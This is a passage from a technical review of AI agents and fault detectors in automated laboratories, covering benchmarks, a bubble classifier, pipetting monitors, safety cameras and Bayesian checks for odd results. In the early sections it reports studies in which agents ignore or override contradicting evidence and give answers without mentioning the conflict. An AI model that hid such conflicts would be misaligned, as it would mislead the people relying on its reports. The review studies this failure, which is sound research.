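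In 68 per cent of the labelled runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53 per cent, it proposed a hypothesis without designing a test. In just 26 per cent, it revised a belief because a result had refuted it.

The 68 per cent is the share of runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, so longer runs give it more chances to fail. An agent that received 20 results per run and had a 5.5 per cent chance of ignoring each one would ignore at least one in about 68 per cent of its runs (1 − 0.945²⁰). Some of the runs without a revised belief may have contained nothing that contradicted the agent's beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, produced the labels.

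Agents ignored evidence more often when following a set procedure (82 per cent of runs) than when testing hypotheses (60 per cent). This matters because laboratories are most likely to leave agents unsupervised on routine work. Ríos-García and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold, the software that manages the model's prompts and tools, made little difference to success. The scaffold accounted for 1.5 per cent of the variation their analysis explained, and reasoning ability for 41.4 per cent.

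A scaffold can still make an agent's reasoning easier to check. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent with an ordinary planning prompt moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence but never wrote down a belief and updated it. A protocol that required this step linked every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. This doesn't guarantee better conclusions, but it could let a chemist reviewing a strange result see which reading led to it.

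In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) used a more direct method with newer models. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells and altered the data files behind them in three ways. One version kept the evidence for the correct answer, another removed it, and the third reversed it so that a different answer became correct. A statistical check confirmed that each edit had the intended effect.

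Agents built on three Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 per cent without any data. When the evidence pointed to a different answer, they followed it in only 61 per cent of runs. Zhang and Li then counted an answer given with the original data as grounded in evidence only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was missing and followed the evidence when it was reversed. By that standard, the score fell from 95 to 41 per cent.

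In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that the question was about. The agent noticed that the gene was missing from the dataset but still chose it as the only option left. Across the runs with evidence removed, agents reported 35 per cent of the time that the data could not settle the question, but in 84 per cent of those cases they still gave the original answer. The format was partly responsible, because it forced a choice. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the agents gave the original answer less than half as often, and their accuracy on intact data did not fall.

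Replacing the gene names with meaningless codes had an even larger effect. On the ten questions about individual genes, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent. The agents could analyse the data, but when they recognised a gene's name, they seem to have sometimes answered from what they already knew about it.

Prior knowledge is sometimes a good reason to doubt new data. If a well-known marker gene appears in the wrong kind of cell, a biologist might well suspect swapped labels before questioning the marker. Similarly, a laboratory reading that contradicts established chemistry often results from a fault. But most of the agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. That is worse than either following the data or openly doubting them, because nobody learns that there is a conflict to investigate.

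### A good fit to the wrong model

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, November 2026) is the most relevant test for laboratories. It gives agents a common measurement problem and, in many of the tasks, a flawed tool for solving it. The agent must find how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how quickly it loses heat to the air. The agent receives data from one heating experiment, designs up to four more, and fits the results with a simulator. For each property it reports a range that it is 95 per cent sure contains the true value.

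In some tasks, the simulator leaves out something that happens in the sample, such as heat escaping through the sides or a glued joint that resists the flow of heat. In one example with a hidden joint, the best fit looked nearly perfect but gave a conductivity 12 per cent too low. The small differences between the fit and the data revealed the problem, because they formed a pattern and reached about 25 times the noise. The A-Lab's software had a similar problem when it fitted X-ray patterns without the correct structure among its candidates.

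The scoring penalises confident errors heavily. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), the score for a range is

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which it misses the true value

and lower is better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores log(0.72 ÷ 0.68), or 0.025. A range of 1.15 to 1.25 is almost as narrow but misses, so it scores 0.036 + 40 × log(1.15 ÷ 0.70), or about 8.7. A very cautious range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60. An agent therefore does best by reporting its uncertainty honestly.

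The nine models each attempted 93 tasks three times. The table shows results for the tasks in which the simulator lacked real physics.

| Model | Ranges containing the true value, default setting | Score, default setting | Best score at any setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0.77 | 0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0.75 | 0.097 |
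| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 1.35 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 2.07 | 2.07 |

The two leading models succeeded without giving wide ranges. GPT-6 Astra's typical error was about 0.2 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for Opus 5.5, and its ranges were about as narrow or narrower. Every model did well on the roughly 30 per cent of tasks that had no flaw, so the good models were not suspicious of everything.

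Astra and Fable stood out because they designed experiments in which the simulator's assumptions held. For example, if a material's conductivity changes with temperature, a simulator that assumes a constant value will be badly wrong after strong heating but nearly right after brief, gentle heating. This approach worked even when Astra failed to name the missing physics. In those cases, 82 per cent of its ranges contained the true value, compared with 77 per cent of Opus's ranges when Opus did name it. Recognising a problem and correcting for it are evidently separate skills, so a laboratory that tests only whether its agent recognises problems may overrate it.

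More computation helped some models. At high reasoning settings, Opus improved more than tenfold and came close to Astra's default performance, but used 13 to 31 times as much reasoning. Advice helped less. Asking models for wider ranges did not help, and explaining the right strategy improved their scores but did not much change how often their ranges contained the true value.

The agents also had to predict the result of an experiment they could not run. For the current Claude models and Astra, the result fell within the range they gave every time, even when the properties they reported were wrong, so checking their predictions would not have exposed the errors. Such a model might work well in a loop that only needs to predict the next measurement, but a loop used to publish a material's conductivity would need an independent check, such as a control sample.

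### Instruments that are always right

These tests almost never include a broken instrument. The FlagEval Team removed blurred and partly hidden photographs from MeasureBench, and the benchmark's answer key records what the dial shows, which may differ from the true pressure or level. At Texas City, the level display showed 78 per cent while the tower overflowed, and a model that read 78 per cent would have been marked correct. Even in the heat-flow test, the thermometers have only random noise, and the flaw is always in the software that interprets their readings.

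*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) comes closer, although its agents used software tools rather than laboratory equipment. In 1,920 trials, the researchers planted one of four faults partway through a task. A tool timed out, disappeared, changed the name of one of its inputs, or returned a corrupted value in the normal format. Only the corrupted value came without an error message, and whether the agents noticed a fault depended largely on whether there was a message. Models trained to reason at length noticed less than their ordinary counterparts but took more action, and they recovered no better overall.

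This is discouraging for laboratories because many instrument faults produce no error message. A crashed program usually reports an error, but a saturated detector or a drifting balance keeps sending numbers in the usual format.

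## Tests of software that detects faults during a run

A fault that produces no error message may still show up in a signal that the planning software never receives, such as the pressure in a pump or the appearance of a pipette tip. A separate program can monitor such signals during the run. Researchers build these programs in two main ways.

A classifier learns from runs that people have labelled as faulty or sound. It can recognise a particular fault very well, but only if someone first collects enough examples, which is hard when the fault is rare. A model of normal operation learns only from sound runs and scores each new run by how far it departs from them. It needs no examples of faults, so it may flag one that nobody foresaw. But it may also flag a harmless change, such as different lighting, and its score alone doesn't show what went wrong.

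### A classifier for air bubbles

*Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory* (Gusev, Kline and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that detects air bubbles in liquid chromatographs at Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments on automated instruments for remote customers. A bubble that reaches the column can shift a peak, distort it or make it disappear. It also makes the pump pressure fluctuate in a characteristic way, so the classifier uses the pressure record instead of the chromatogram.

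The company had records of about 25,000 runs, too many for an expert to label, so the team used active learning, in which a model trained on a few labels selects the runs for the expert to label next. The expert began with 93 affected runs. An early model picked out 287 more that were probably affected and 213 that it could not classify with confidence. After another round, the expert had identified 700 affected runs in all.

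The final training set combined these 700 with 7,000 runs treated as unaffected. The expert had confirmed only 261 of the 7,000. The team sampled the rest from runs that the previous model rated less than 5 per cent likely to have bubbles.

For the main test, an expert labelled all 967 runs in a new set collected after the classifier went into service. The classifier's accuracy was 0.96 and its F1 score 0.92. The counts below are reconstructed to fit both scores, assuming the classifier missed as many bubbles as it falsely reported.

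| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bubbles | 222 | 19 |
| No bubbles | 19 | 707 |

Accuracy is the share of all runs that the classifier judged correctly, here (222 + 707) ÷ 967, or 0.96. Recall is the share of faulty runs that set off an alarm, 222 ÷ (222 + 19), or 0.92. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, which is also 0.92 here because the two kinds of error are equally common. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

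F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. Accuracy is less useful when faults are rare. If one run in 100 is faulty, a program that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of zero.

The two published scores also imply that about a quarter of the test runs had bubbles, regardless of how the errors were divided. Gusev and colleagues had expected about 1 per cent. Because bubbles were more common than that, they compared eight chromatographs, each with at least 100 runs. One instrument had noticeably more runs with a high bubble score. Staff found faulty check valves, which are meant to stop liquid flowing backwards, and replaced them. High scores were less common in the three months after the repair than in the three months before.

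The broken valves confirm the classifier's result more directly than a test score could, though for only one instrument. The laboratory already ran qualification tests with known standards every week or month, but the classifier appeared to be more sensitive to this problem. A weekly test can easily miss an intermittent fault, whereas the classifier checks every run.

Gusev and colleagues estimate that more than 90 per cent of the time, bubbles make no appreciable difference to the results that the qualification tests check, so discarding every run flagged for bubbles would waste a lot of good data. The classifier runs after the experiment has finished and only adds a bubble probability to the record. The team suggests automatic repeats as a future step, but a repeat is impossible if the first run has used up the whole sample, as can happen when chemists use the instrument to purify a product.

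### Checking a pipetting robot before and during a run

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of normal operation on the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost robot that moves liquids between wells. The OT-2 has no sensor to tell whether a pipette has picked up or released liquid. If a tip is missing, the robot can still make the movements of a transfer and log it as successful.

Before the run, AEGIS uses a language model to check the robot's code against 22 rules for particular laboratory methods. One rule covers PCR, the method Immensa used to detect genetic material. Under this rule, a pipette tip that has touched a sample containing DNA must not then touch the control that should contain none. Code that breaks the rule can run without an error and still ruin the control.

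The team tested this check on 24 programs, including 13 with a planted error. All five language models found every planted error. They also flagged two official Opentrons tutorials that contained a real mistake. After the team counted those two as faulty, the best models had one false alarm each, giving an F1 score of 0.97. Without the rules, four of the five models raised six to eight false alarms. A simpler program that searched for fixed patterns in the code missed five errors. Each planted error broke one of the 22 listed rules, so the test does not measure how well the system finds mistakes that no rule covers.

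During the run, a webcam photographs the pipette. The software crops the image of the tip at four moments: as it draws liquid, as it moves, as it dispenses and just afterwards. Each crop has 48 × 48 pixels, so one transfer becomes a list of 9,216 brightness values. From 26 normal transfers, the team derived 15 basic patterns that could be combined to rebuild most of the variation between them, a technique called principal component analysis. The anomaly score is the part of a new transfer that these patterns cannot reproduce:

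score = Σ (measured brightness − rebuilt brightness)²

For example, normal transfers do not leave a column of red dye in the tip after dispensing, so the patterns rebuild it poorly and the score rises.

Typical anomaly scores differed by a factor of about two between sessions, partly because of the lighting. AEGIS therefore uses the first six wells of each run to establish a normal range. If a later well's score falls outside this range, a vision-language model, Claude Opus 4.7, examines the pictures from three perspectives (sceptical, routine and expert) within one request. AEGIS pauses the robot if the model finds a failure from any of the three perspectives, but never because of the anomaly score alone.

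In live tests, the team planted one fault per run and repeated each condition five times. They also tried sending the vision-language model every well after the first six.

| Planted fault | Liquid | Caught, doubtful wells sent to the model | Caught, every well sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the liquid dispensed | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Only part of the liquid dispensed | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
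| Only part of the liquid dispensed | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Tip missing | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

Even five detections in five attempts would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 57 per cent. The failure with water is still a serious limitation, because many laboratory liquids are just as clear. Water in a transparent tip has very little contrast from the side, and the tip covers few pixels in the webcam image. The system detected the fault with water only once, with low confidence and the wrong fault label. In another run, it paused in response to a normal well of water.

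Sending every well to the vision-language model did not help detect when the robot had drawn up no liquid, because a tip should be empty after dispensing. The anomaly score also uses the picture taken while the tip is moving, when an empty tip is abnormal. Checking every well with the model would also raise the estimated cost of a 96-well plate from $1.63 to $10.33.

On average, the robot stopped 13.3 seconds after the failed transfer. The system waited 4 seconds for the pictures and 5.5 seconds for the model's answer, and the robot then had to reach a point in its program where it could pause. The delay was short enough in the demonstration because the robot discarded its tip after every well. If it had reused a tip across wells, it could have contaminated the next well before stopping.

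Setty and colleagues also tested the anomaly score on its own, using recorded transfers. For each test, they left out one plate and built the model from the others. The score detected 23 of 36 planted faults.

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the liquid dispensed | 3 of 3 |
| Half dispensed | 2 of 3 |
| Three-quarters dispensed | 1 of 3 |
| Other partial dispenses | 11 of 15 |
| Nothing dispensed | 5 of 6 |
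| Air bubble in the tip | 1 of 6 |

The anomaly score caught 8 of 12 faults with water, the same as with red dye, so it could detect some water faults that the full system missed in the live tests.

The team reports a precision of 0.79 and an F1 score of 0.71 for this test. The detector raised a false alarm for 6 of the 10 normal wells. A program that raised an alarm for every well would have had a precision of 36 ÷ 46, or 0.78, and an F1 score of 0.88. At this threshold, then, an alarm gives almost no information about whether a well is faulty.

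With only ten normal wells, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent. The underlying score is also better than these results suggest. A randomly chosen faulty transfer scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 80 per cent of the time. The weak point is probably the threshold, which the team set for each plate from a single normal well. The live system used six wells, with the vision-language model for confirmation, so its false-alarm rate was probably much lower.

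### Measuring pressure inside the pipette

More expensive robots detect many of the same faults without a camera. Setty and colleagues put the price of Hamilton and Tecan robots with pressure monitoring at $100,000 to $300,000. According to Hamilton's guide *Pressure data affecting automated pipetting accuracy*, each pipetting channel has a sensor in the air between the piston and the liquid. The pressure falls as the piston draws up liquid, then settles slightly below atmospheric pressure.

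A clog makes the pressure fall much further than usual, a container that runs empty leaves it too high, and foam makes the curve erratic. The laboratory records curves from good transfers and sets limits around them. According to documentation from UniteLabs, the plunger stops if the pressure leaves these limits during a transfer. The robot can therefore react before it has finished drawing up the liquid, whereas AEGIS took about 13 seconds to stop the robot after a failed transfer.

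The colour of the liquid makes no difference, because the pressure depends on its weight. Once the liquid is at rest,

pressure inside = atmospheric pressure − ρgh

where ρ is the liquid's density, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the height of the liquid in the tip. A 4-centimetre column of water lowers the pressure by 1,000 × 9.8 × 0.04, or about 390 pascals. If the pipette draws up only 3 centimetres, the difference is about 100 pascals smaller. That is only a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, but it is the same for water as for red dye.

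Pressure is a less reliable measure of volume when the liquid's density is unknown. A 3-centimetre column of a liquid one-third denser than water would give the same final pressure as 4 centimetres of water. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Micropipetting Detection Technology of Automatic Enzyme Immunoassay Analyzer*, therefore used pressure to detect failed transfers and a camera to measure the volume of liquid in the tip. They also note that setting limits from recorded curves takes many repeat runs when samples and volumes vary, which could burden a self-driving laboratory that keeps changing its mixtures.

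The monitoring equipment can fail too. Tecan's *Troubleshooting pressure monitored pipetting PMP errors* warns that communication problems can prevent the software from evaluating a pressure curve within 10 seconds after the plunger stops. A normal curve shows that the pipette handled liquid normally, but not that it was the right liquid or went into the right well.

Pressure monitoring has a longer record of practical use than the camera systems. The contract laboratory Enthalpy Analytical said in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2010) that it had not trusted robots to prepare blood plasma samples until Hamilton introduced pressure monitoring. But neither that account nor Hamilton's guide gives detection or false-alarm rates, so they do not show how much better pressure monitoring is than a webcam.

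Cheaper robots are also getting more sensors. The newer Opentrons Flex has pressure sensors and pauses if it finds an empty well or the pressure in the pipette is too high. A person can then refill the well, change the tip or cancel the run. Opentrons' *Protocol Run* explains that software before version 8.0.0 cancelled the run whenever an error occurred. It also explains that the tip sensor is off during a partial pickup of one, two or three tips, so if the pickup fails, the run continues until something else goes wrong.

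### Cameras that look for people and fires

Some detectors monitor the room instead of the experiment. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a University of Liverpool laboratory that has three mobile robots. The system uses ordinary cameras to detect people without lab coats and people who may have collapsed, and infrared cameras to detect excessive heat. It can play spoken warnings, message staff and move the robots, whose lithium batteries could make a fire worse.

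The paper's summary gives scores of 88 per cent for spotting hazards and 95 per cent for decisions. Neither figure measures how well the system detects fires.

The 88 per cent figure appears to be the average of two results on photographs of one to three people, some partly hidden. LLaVA-Phi3 was the best model for posture, classifying 90.3 per cent of images correctly, and LLaVA-7B was the best for lab coats, with 86.1 per cent. Neither model averaged 88 per cent across both tasks.

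Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported 97 per cent for spotting hazards in an earlier version of the paper, which did not include the harder images with several people. On images of one person, LLaVA-Phi3 identified lab coats correctly in 74 per cent of cases when the system asked one yes-or-no question, and in 97.5 per cent when it asked three questions and searched the answers for keywords. The keyword method scored 82.8 per cent on the harder images. One of the keywords was "white", so a person in a white shirt might well pass as wearing a lab coat.

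The 95 per cent figure is how often a model chose suitable places for the three robots to go after an accident or fire. Each condition had only ten trials, so the figure is equivalent to 19 successes in 20. It applies only when ordinary software had already removed the unsafe positions from the list of options. Most of the safety came from this filter, since models that received a map without a list succeeded in 30 of 80 trials, and some of their answers put robots close to the hazard.

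To detect fires, the system uses a simple temperature limit. For the tests, the team set it at 55 °C, which a hotplate could safely reach, and lit no fires. In normal use, this limit would cause a false alarm whenever a reaction in a camera's view ran at 70 °C, so a laboratory would need a different limit for each piece of equipment. The infrared reading takes about 0.3 seconds to arrive, but Munguia-Galeano and colleagues warn that a solvent fire can spread before the robots have time to move.

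The team tested the system by replaying recordings in which people acted out the collapses. The results support the team's conclusion that the system is not ready for full use as a safety system and that the models are better suited to alerting people than to making safety decisions. Ordinary smoke detectors and emergency shut-offs should remain the main protection, as the team recommends.

### Why most alarms can be false

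A detector's precision in a test depends on how many faulty runs the test contains. About a quarter of the runs in the bubble test were faulty, as were 36 of the 46 wells that the AEGIS anomaly score had to judge. In a well-maintained laboratory, the base rate (the share of all runs that are faulty) may be much lower. The share of alarms that are real is then

share real = (r × b) ÷ [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

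where r is the recall, b the base rate and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound runs that set off an alarm.

In the reconstructed counts for the bubble classifier, the detection rate r is 92 per cent and the false-alarm rate f is 19 ÷ 726, or 2.6 per cent. If one run in 100 is faulty, then in 10,000 runs the classifier catches 92 of the 100 faulty runs and flags about 259 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 92 of the about 351 alarms, or 26 per cent, are real, although precision in the test was about 92 per cent.

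The next table applies the same calculation to the AEGIS anomaly score, which had a recall of 64 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 60 per cent. The table also includes the Chemist Eye posture check with LLaVA-Phi3, which recognised 97 per cent of the people on the floor or in a similar position but raised a false alarm for 17 per cent of the others.

| Detector | Real alarms if 1 case in 10 is a fault | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
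|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble classifier | 80% | 26% | 3% |
| Posture check | 39% | 5% | 0.6% |
| AEGIS anomaly score alone | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

The base rates in the last two columns are realistic for some faults. In the Liverpool catalysis experiment, only about 0.3 per cent of liquid doses were wrong by a full step. Collapses of people in a laboratory are far rarer. The posture check took about 12 seconds per image, so running it continuously on one standing person would produce 300 checks an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent, about 50 of those would be false alarms. Requiring several detections in a row would reduce that number, but only to a limited extent, because successive pictures of the same scene tend to produce the same mistake.

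For rare faults, reducing the false-alarm rate usually increases the share of alarms that are real more than raising recall does. If the bubble classifier caught every faulty run, that share would rise only from 26 to 28 per cent when 1 run in 100 is faulty. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent instead would raise it to about half. Even if it produces no false alarms, a test must include about 300 sound runs to rule out a false-alarm rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

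A second check can help a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With two independent detectors as good as the bubble classifier, 93 per cent of the alarms on which both agreed would be real at a base rate of 1 in 100, but recall would drop from 92 to 85 per cent. Asking the same model again is much less useful. Setty and colleagues took a majority vote from three separate requests to a vision-language model, but the answers tended to be wrong on the same borderline cases. A different kind of measurement, such as weighing the plate, is more likely to be independent.

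Several alarms together can also be informative when a single alarm is not. A healthy chromatograph with bubbles in 1 of every 100 runs would set off the bubble classifier about 3.5 times in 100 runs. If a worn valve put bubbles in a quarter of the runs, the classifier would raise about 25 alarms. A laboratory could therefore reasonably let a run continue after one alarm, but it should inspect an instrument that produces 25. Where to set the threshold also depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed fault would do.

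### Faults that nobody planted or labelled

All of these scores apply to faults that researchers anticipated when they built the test. Performance can fall even when the faults are familiar and only the surroundings change. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated laboratory robots and introduced 11 types of failure, such as dropping an object or leaving out a step. They trained a vision-language model to detect these failures from pictures.

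| Test images | Correct yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|
| Familiar objects and scenes | 90.8% |
| New scenes | 85.6% |
| New objects | 79.2% |
| New objects and new scenes | 71.0% |

GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 52.3 per cent on the familiar scenes, little better than guessing. The trained model's accuracy at finding when the failure happened also fell, from 77 per cent on familiar images to 41 per cent when both the objects and the scene were new. Wang and colleagues trained it entirely on simulated images, so a real laboratory would be another change from its training data. None of these tests used a kind of failure missing from the training data, which would presumably be harder still to detect.

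A more basic limitation of the bubble classifier is that it estimates only the probability of bubbles. Gusev and colleagues found pressure records that suggested loose fittings, empty solvent bottles or failing pumps, but they did not train the classifier to identify these faults. It may report one as a bubble or give it a low score, so a run with a low score probably had no bubbles but may have had another fault. The team proposes collecting more examples of these faults, or creating them deliberately, so that a later version can distinguish them.

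A model of normal operation should do better with unfamiliar faults because it needs no labels for them. AEGIS loses part of this advantage because it uses a vision-language model to confirm each anomaly. That model can classify a failure only as a partial dispense, a failure to draw up liquid or a missing tip. An unfamiliar fault might produce a high anomaly score but go unconfirmed because it fits none of these categories.

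AEGIS also depends on the first six wells being normal. Its method tolerates one bad well among them, but not a fault that affects all six. If the pipette has dispensed too little since the start of the run, the software will treat that amount as normal, and a well with the correct amount might look unusual. At Immensa, the threshold was wrong from the start, so a detector calibrated on the laboratory's own early results would have had the same problem.

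Neither design can detect a fault that does not affect the signal it monitors. A dimming ultraviolet lamp can distort a chromatogram without changing the pump pressure, and a pipette can transfer the right volume of the wrong chemical. In these cases, adding a different sensor or a control sample would help more than improving the model.

Researchers could partly test how a detector handles unfamiliar faults by leaving one type out of its development and using that type only in the final test. This would still cover only faults that someone had thought of. To look for others, a laboratory can pick runs at random from those that set off no alarm and check them by an independent method. If it checked 300 and found nothing wrong, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of such runs had a fault that this method could detect. In the bubble test, an expert similarly labelled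 all 967 runs, including those the classifier had passed, but was looking for bubbles and had only the pressure record to go by.

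## Telling a failed measurement from a real surprise

A pressure record or a camera can show that a run was abnormal, but an unexpected reaction also produces abnormal readings. Software that discards every odd reading will eventually discard a discovery, but if it passes them all to the optimiser, the optimiser will base some of its next experiments on faulty measurements.

Bayes' rule offers a way to weigh the two explanations. The chemist starts with the odds of a fault before any further checks, then multiplies them by how much better a fault predicts the new evidence than a real effect does:

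odds of a fault, after = odds before × [P(evidence if fault) ÷ P(evidence if real)]

Suppose a robot reports a yield of 95 per cent where the model predicted 60. The laboratory estimates from past records that faults produce a reading this strange in about one run in 50, and real effects in about one run in 1,000. The odds therefore start at 20 to 1 in favour of a fault.

The robot measures again and gets the same result. A passing fault, such as an air bubble, would repeat only one time in ten, while a real effect would always repeat. The odds that the result is a fault rather than a real effect therefore drop from 20:1 to 2:1. A second matching repeat brings them to 1:5. The chance that the effect is real rises from 5 per cent to 33 per cent after the first repeat and 83 per cent after the second.

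The starting odds are the least certain part of this calculation, and they strongly affect the result. If real effects of this size turned up only once in 10,000 runs, the odds would start at 200 to 1 in favor of a fault, and two matching repeats would still leave a fault twice as likely as a discovery. Assuming that a real effect always repeats is also too generous, because the sample may degrade between measurements. If a real effect repeats nine times in ten, one failed repeat multiplies the odds of a fault by nine but doesn't rule out a discovery.

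### Why repeats cannot expose a lasting fault

A miscalibrated detector gives the same wrong answer every time, so a matching repeat is as likely with a miscalibrated detector as with a real effect. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, and the repeat doesn't change the odds that the effect is real.

The next table splits the 20 parts of fault into 15 for passing faults and 5 for lasting ones. It assumes that a control sample would expose nine in ten lasting faults, and that a second method would agree with a faulty reading by coincidence one time in 20.

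| Evidence so far | Passing fault | Lasting fault | Real effect | Chance it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 15 | 5 | 1 | 5% |
| One matching repeat | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 13% |
| Two matching repeats | 0.15 | 5 | 1 | 16% |
| Control sample also reads correctly | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 | 61% |
| Second method also agrees | 0.0075 | 0.025 | 1 | 97% |

Without the control, no number of repeats would raise the chance above 17 per cent. This happened with the two matching broad-peak yields in the flow-chemistry campaign.

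A control sample helps only if the fault would affect it too. A detector that saturates at high readings will still measure a control in the middle of its range correctly. If the control reads wrongly, the instrument needs attention, but the original effect could still be real, so the laboratory has to measure the sample again after the repair.

Another way to find a lasting fault is to swap parts and see whether the error moves with them. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did this with VERID, a Google system that lets AI agents run a liquid-handling robot. VERID keeps an up-to-date digital model of the workbench, including the volume in every well, and simulates each set of commands before the robot carries them out. It also stores video and logs of the run. The team tested VERID with food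 dyes and water.

In one test, the wells filled by channel 8 of an eight-channel pipette absorbed 28 to 47 per cent less light than the others. The obvious explanation was that channel 8 was delivering too little dye. When the agent repeated the procedure, the wells filled by channel 8 again absorbed less light.

Channel 8 delivered the right amount of dye but appeared to fall short because the other seven channels delivered too much. Eight tips did not fit into the dye trough together, so the agent had been stirring the dye with channels 1 to 7 only. Stirring coated those tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells and added about 4.9 microlitres to an intended 12. When the agent stirred with channels 2 to 8 in a diagnostic run, the shortfall moved to channel 1. When all the tips started dry, the eight channels delivered the same amount.

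Seven of the eight channels were wrong and agreed with one another. A majority vote would therefore have rejected the only correct one.

The agent designed this diagnostic itself, but in another test it needed a person's help. Each step of a dilution series should have halved the concentration, but for most of the dyes it fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing. The operator saw in side-view video that the pipette tips were at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, so roughly 69 per cent of the dye went on to the next well instead of 50. Some tips were also blocked because they were pressed flat against the well floor. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and improving the mixing increased the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99. Delley and colleagues point out that replication alone could not have fixed either problem.

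### A protein screen with and without its controls

Google Research's post *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026) presents VERID alongside a separate project on molecules that bind proteins. A Chinese news report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), conflates the two, so a false improvement in that project's protein screen appears to be a VERID result. Google describes the screen in a different paper, *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026). People carried out the bench work for the screen.

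An aptamer is a short strand of DNA whose folded shape binds a particular protein. In each of three rounds, AI agents designed about 1,000 strands, mostly for the proteins myoglobin and thrombin. The researchers attached each protein to magnetic beads, added the DNA, washed away whatever did not stick and sequenced the rest. A strand counted as enriched if it made up a larger share of the DNA after washing than before.

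A strand can also be enriched because it sticks to the bead, or to almost any protein, so the team tested every pool on bare beads and on beads carrying the other protein.

After correction for binding to bare beads, the hit rate among new myoglobin designs was 10.2 per cent (20 of 196) in the first round and 3.7 per cent (9 of 244) in the second. Without the correction, the second round looked like an improvement, because the share of the pool enriched at least twofold rose from 6.5 to 12.4 per cent. The experiment had included bare beads since the first round, so the analysis could expose the false improvement without a new control.

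One of the agents traced the problem to G-quadruplexes, compact folds that form in DNA rich in the base guanine. G-quadruplexes made up 97 per cent of the strands that bound indiscriminately. The agent also found that G-quadruplexes designed for thrombin stuck to myoglobin about twice as often as the strands designed for myoglobin did, as one would expect if the DNA was sticky rather than recognising its targets. In the third round, the agents mostly chose other shapes, and the corrected hit rate rose to 33.5 per cent (184 of 549).

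Cutts and colleagues also report a specificity figure for myoglobin, which went from 75.0 to 19.1 and back to 72.4 per cent. This figure is harder to interpret than the corrected hit rate, and is weaker evidence of a recovery, because it depends partly on how many myoglobin designs are in the pool. In the second round, only 17 of the 89 strands that bound myoglobin in the comparison came from the 183 myoglobin designs. The third pool had 549 new myoglobin designs, which would raise the figure even if the strands were no better.

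Two people ran the third round of the screen independently. Before the results were corrected for strands sticking to the beads, they agreed on whether myoglobin had enriched a strand in 90 per cent of cases. This makes a slip at the bench unlikely. But their readings on bare beads also agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.75, so strands sticking to the beads could have contributed to the agreement.

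The evidence for the myoglobin hits still lacks a working positive control. The team included four published aptamers for each protein as controls. All four thrombin aptamers bound their target, but none of the four myoglobin aptamers did, so the myoglobin screen has never detected a strand that chemists already believed would bind. The agents blamed the salt in the buffer, among other things, and suggested changes, but the researchers left the conditions unchanged to keep the rounds comparable.

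The second method covered only thrombin. The team made eight strands individually, attached a fluorescent label and measured how much of each stuck. The results matched the sequencing closely (correlation 0.90), which rules out errors from copying or sequencing the DNA as the main explanation. But this method also used protein on magnetic beads, so it could have the same weakness as the first. Cutts and colleagues plan tests that do not depend on labels.

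A classifier trained on early results without the bead correction learned to favour runs of guanine, and its predictions for later pools went in the wrong direction. The correction can also cause errors. The agent subtracted the enrichment predicted from the bare beads for myoglobin, but found that doing the same for thrombin would have added false hits because the fitted line sloped downwards. For thrombin, it recommended comparing the two enrichments as a ratio instead.

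### How to record a failed measurement

After a failure, the control program has to decide what to report to the optimiser. Researchers have proposed several rules, and the right one depends mainly on whether the recipe or the equipment caused the failure.

The simplest way to handle a failed result is to leave it out and fit the surrogate model to the rest. This suits an equipment fault, but an optimiser that receives no new data calculates the same scores as before and may propose the same recipe again. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of handling failures on test problems in which some recipes always fail. On four problems with continuous settings, a program that ignored failures used 63 to 94 per cent of its experiments on recipes that could not work.

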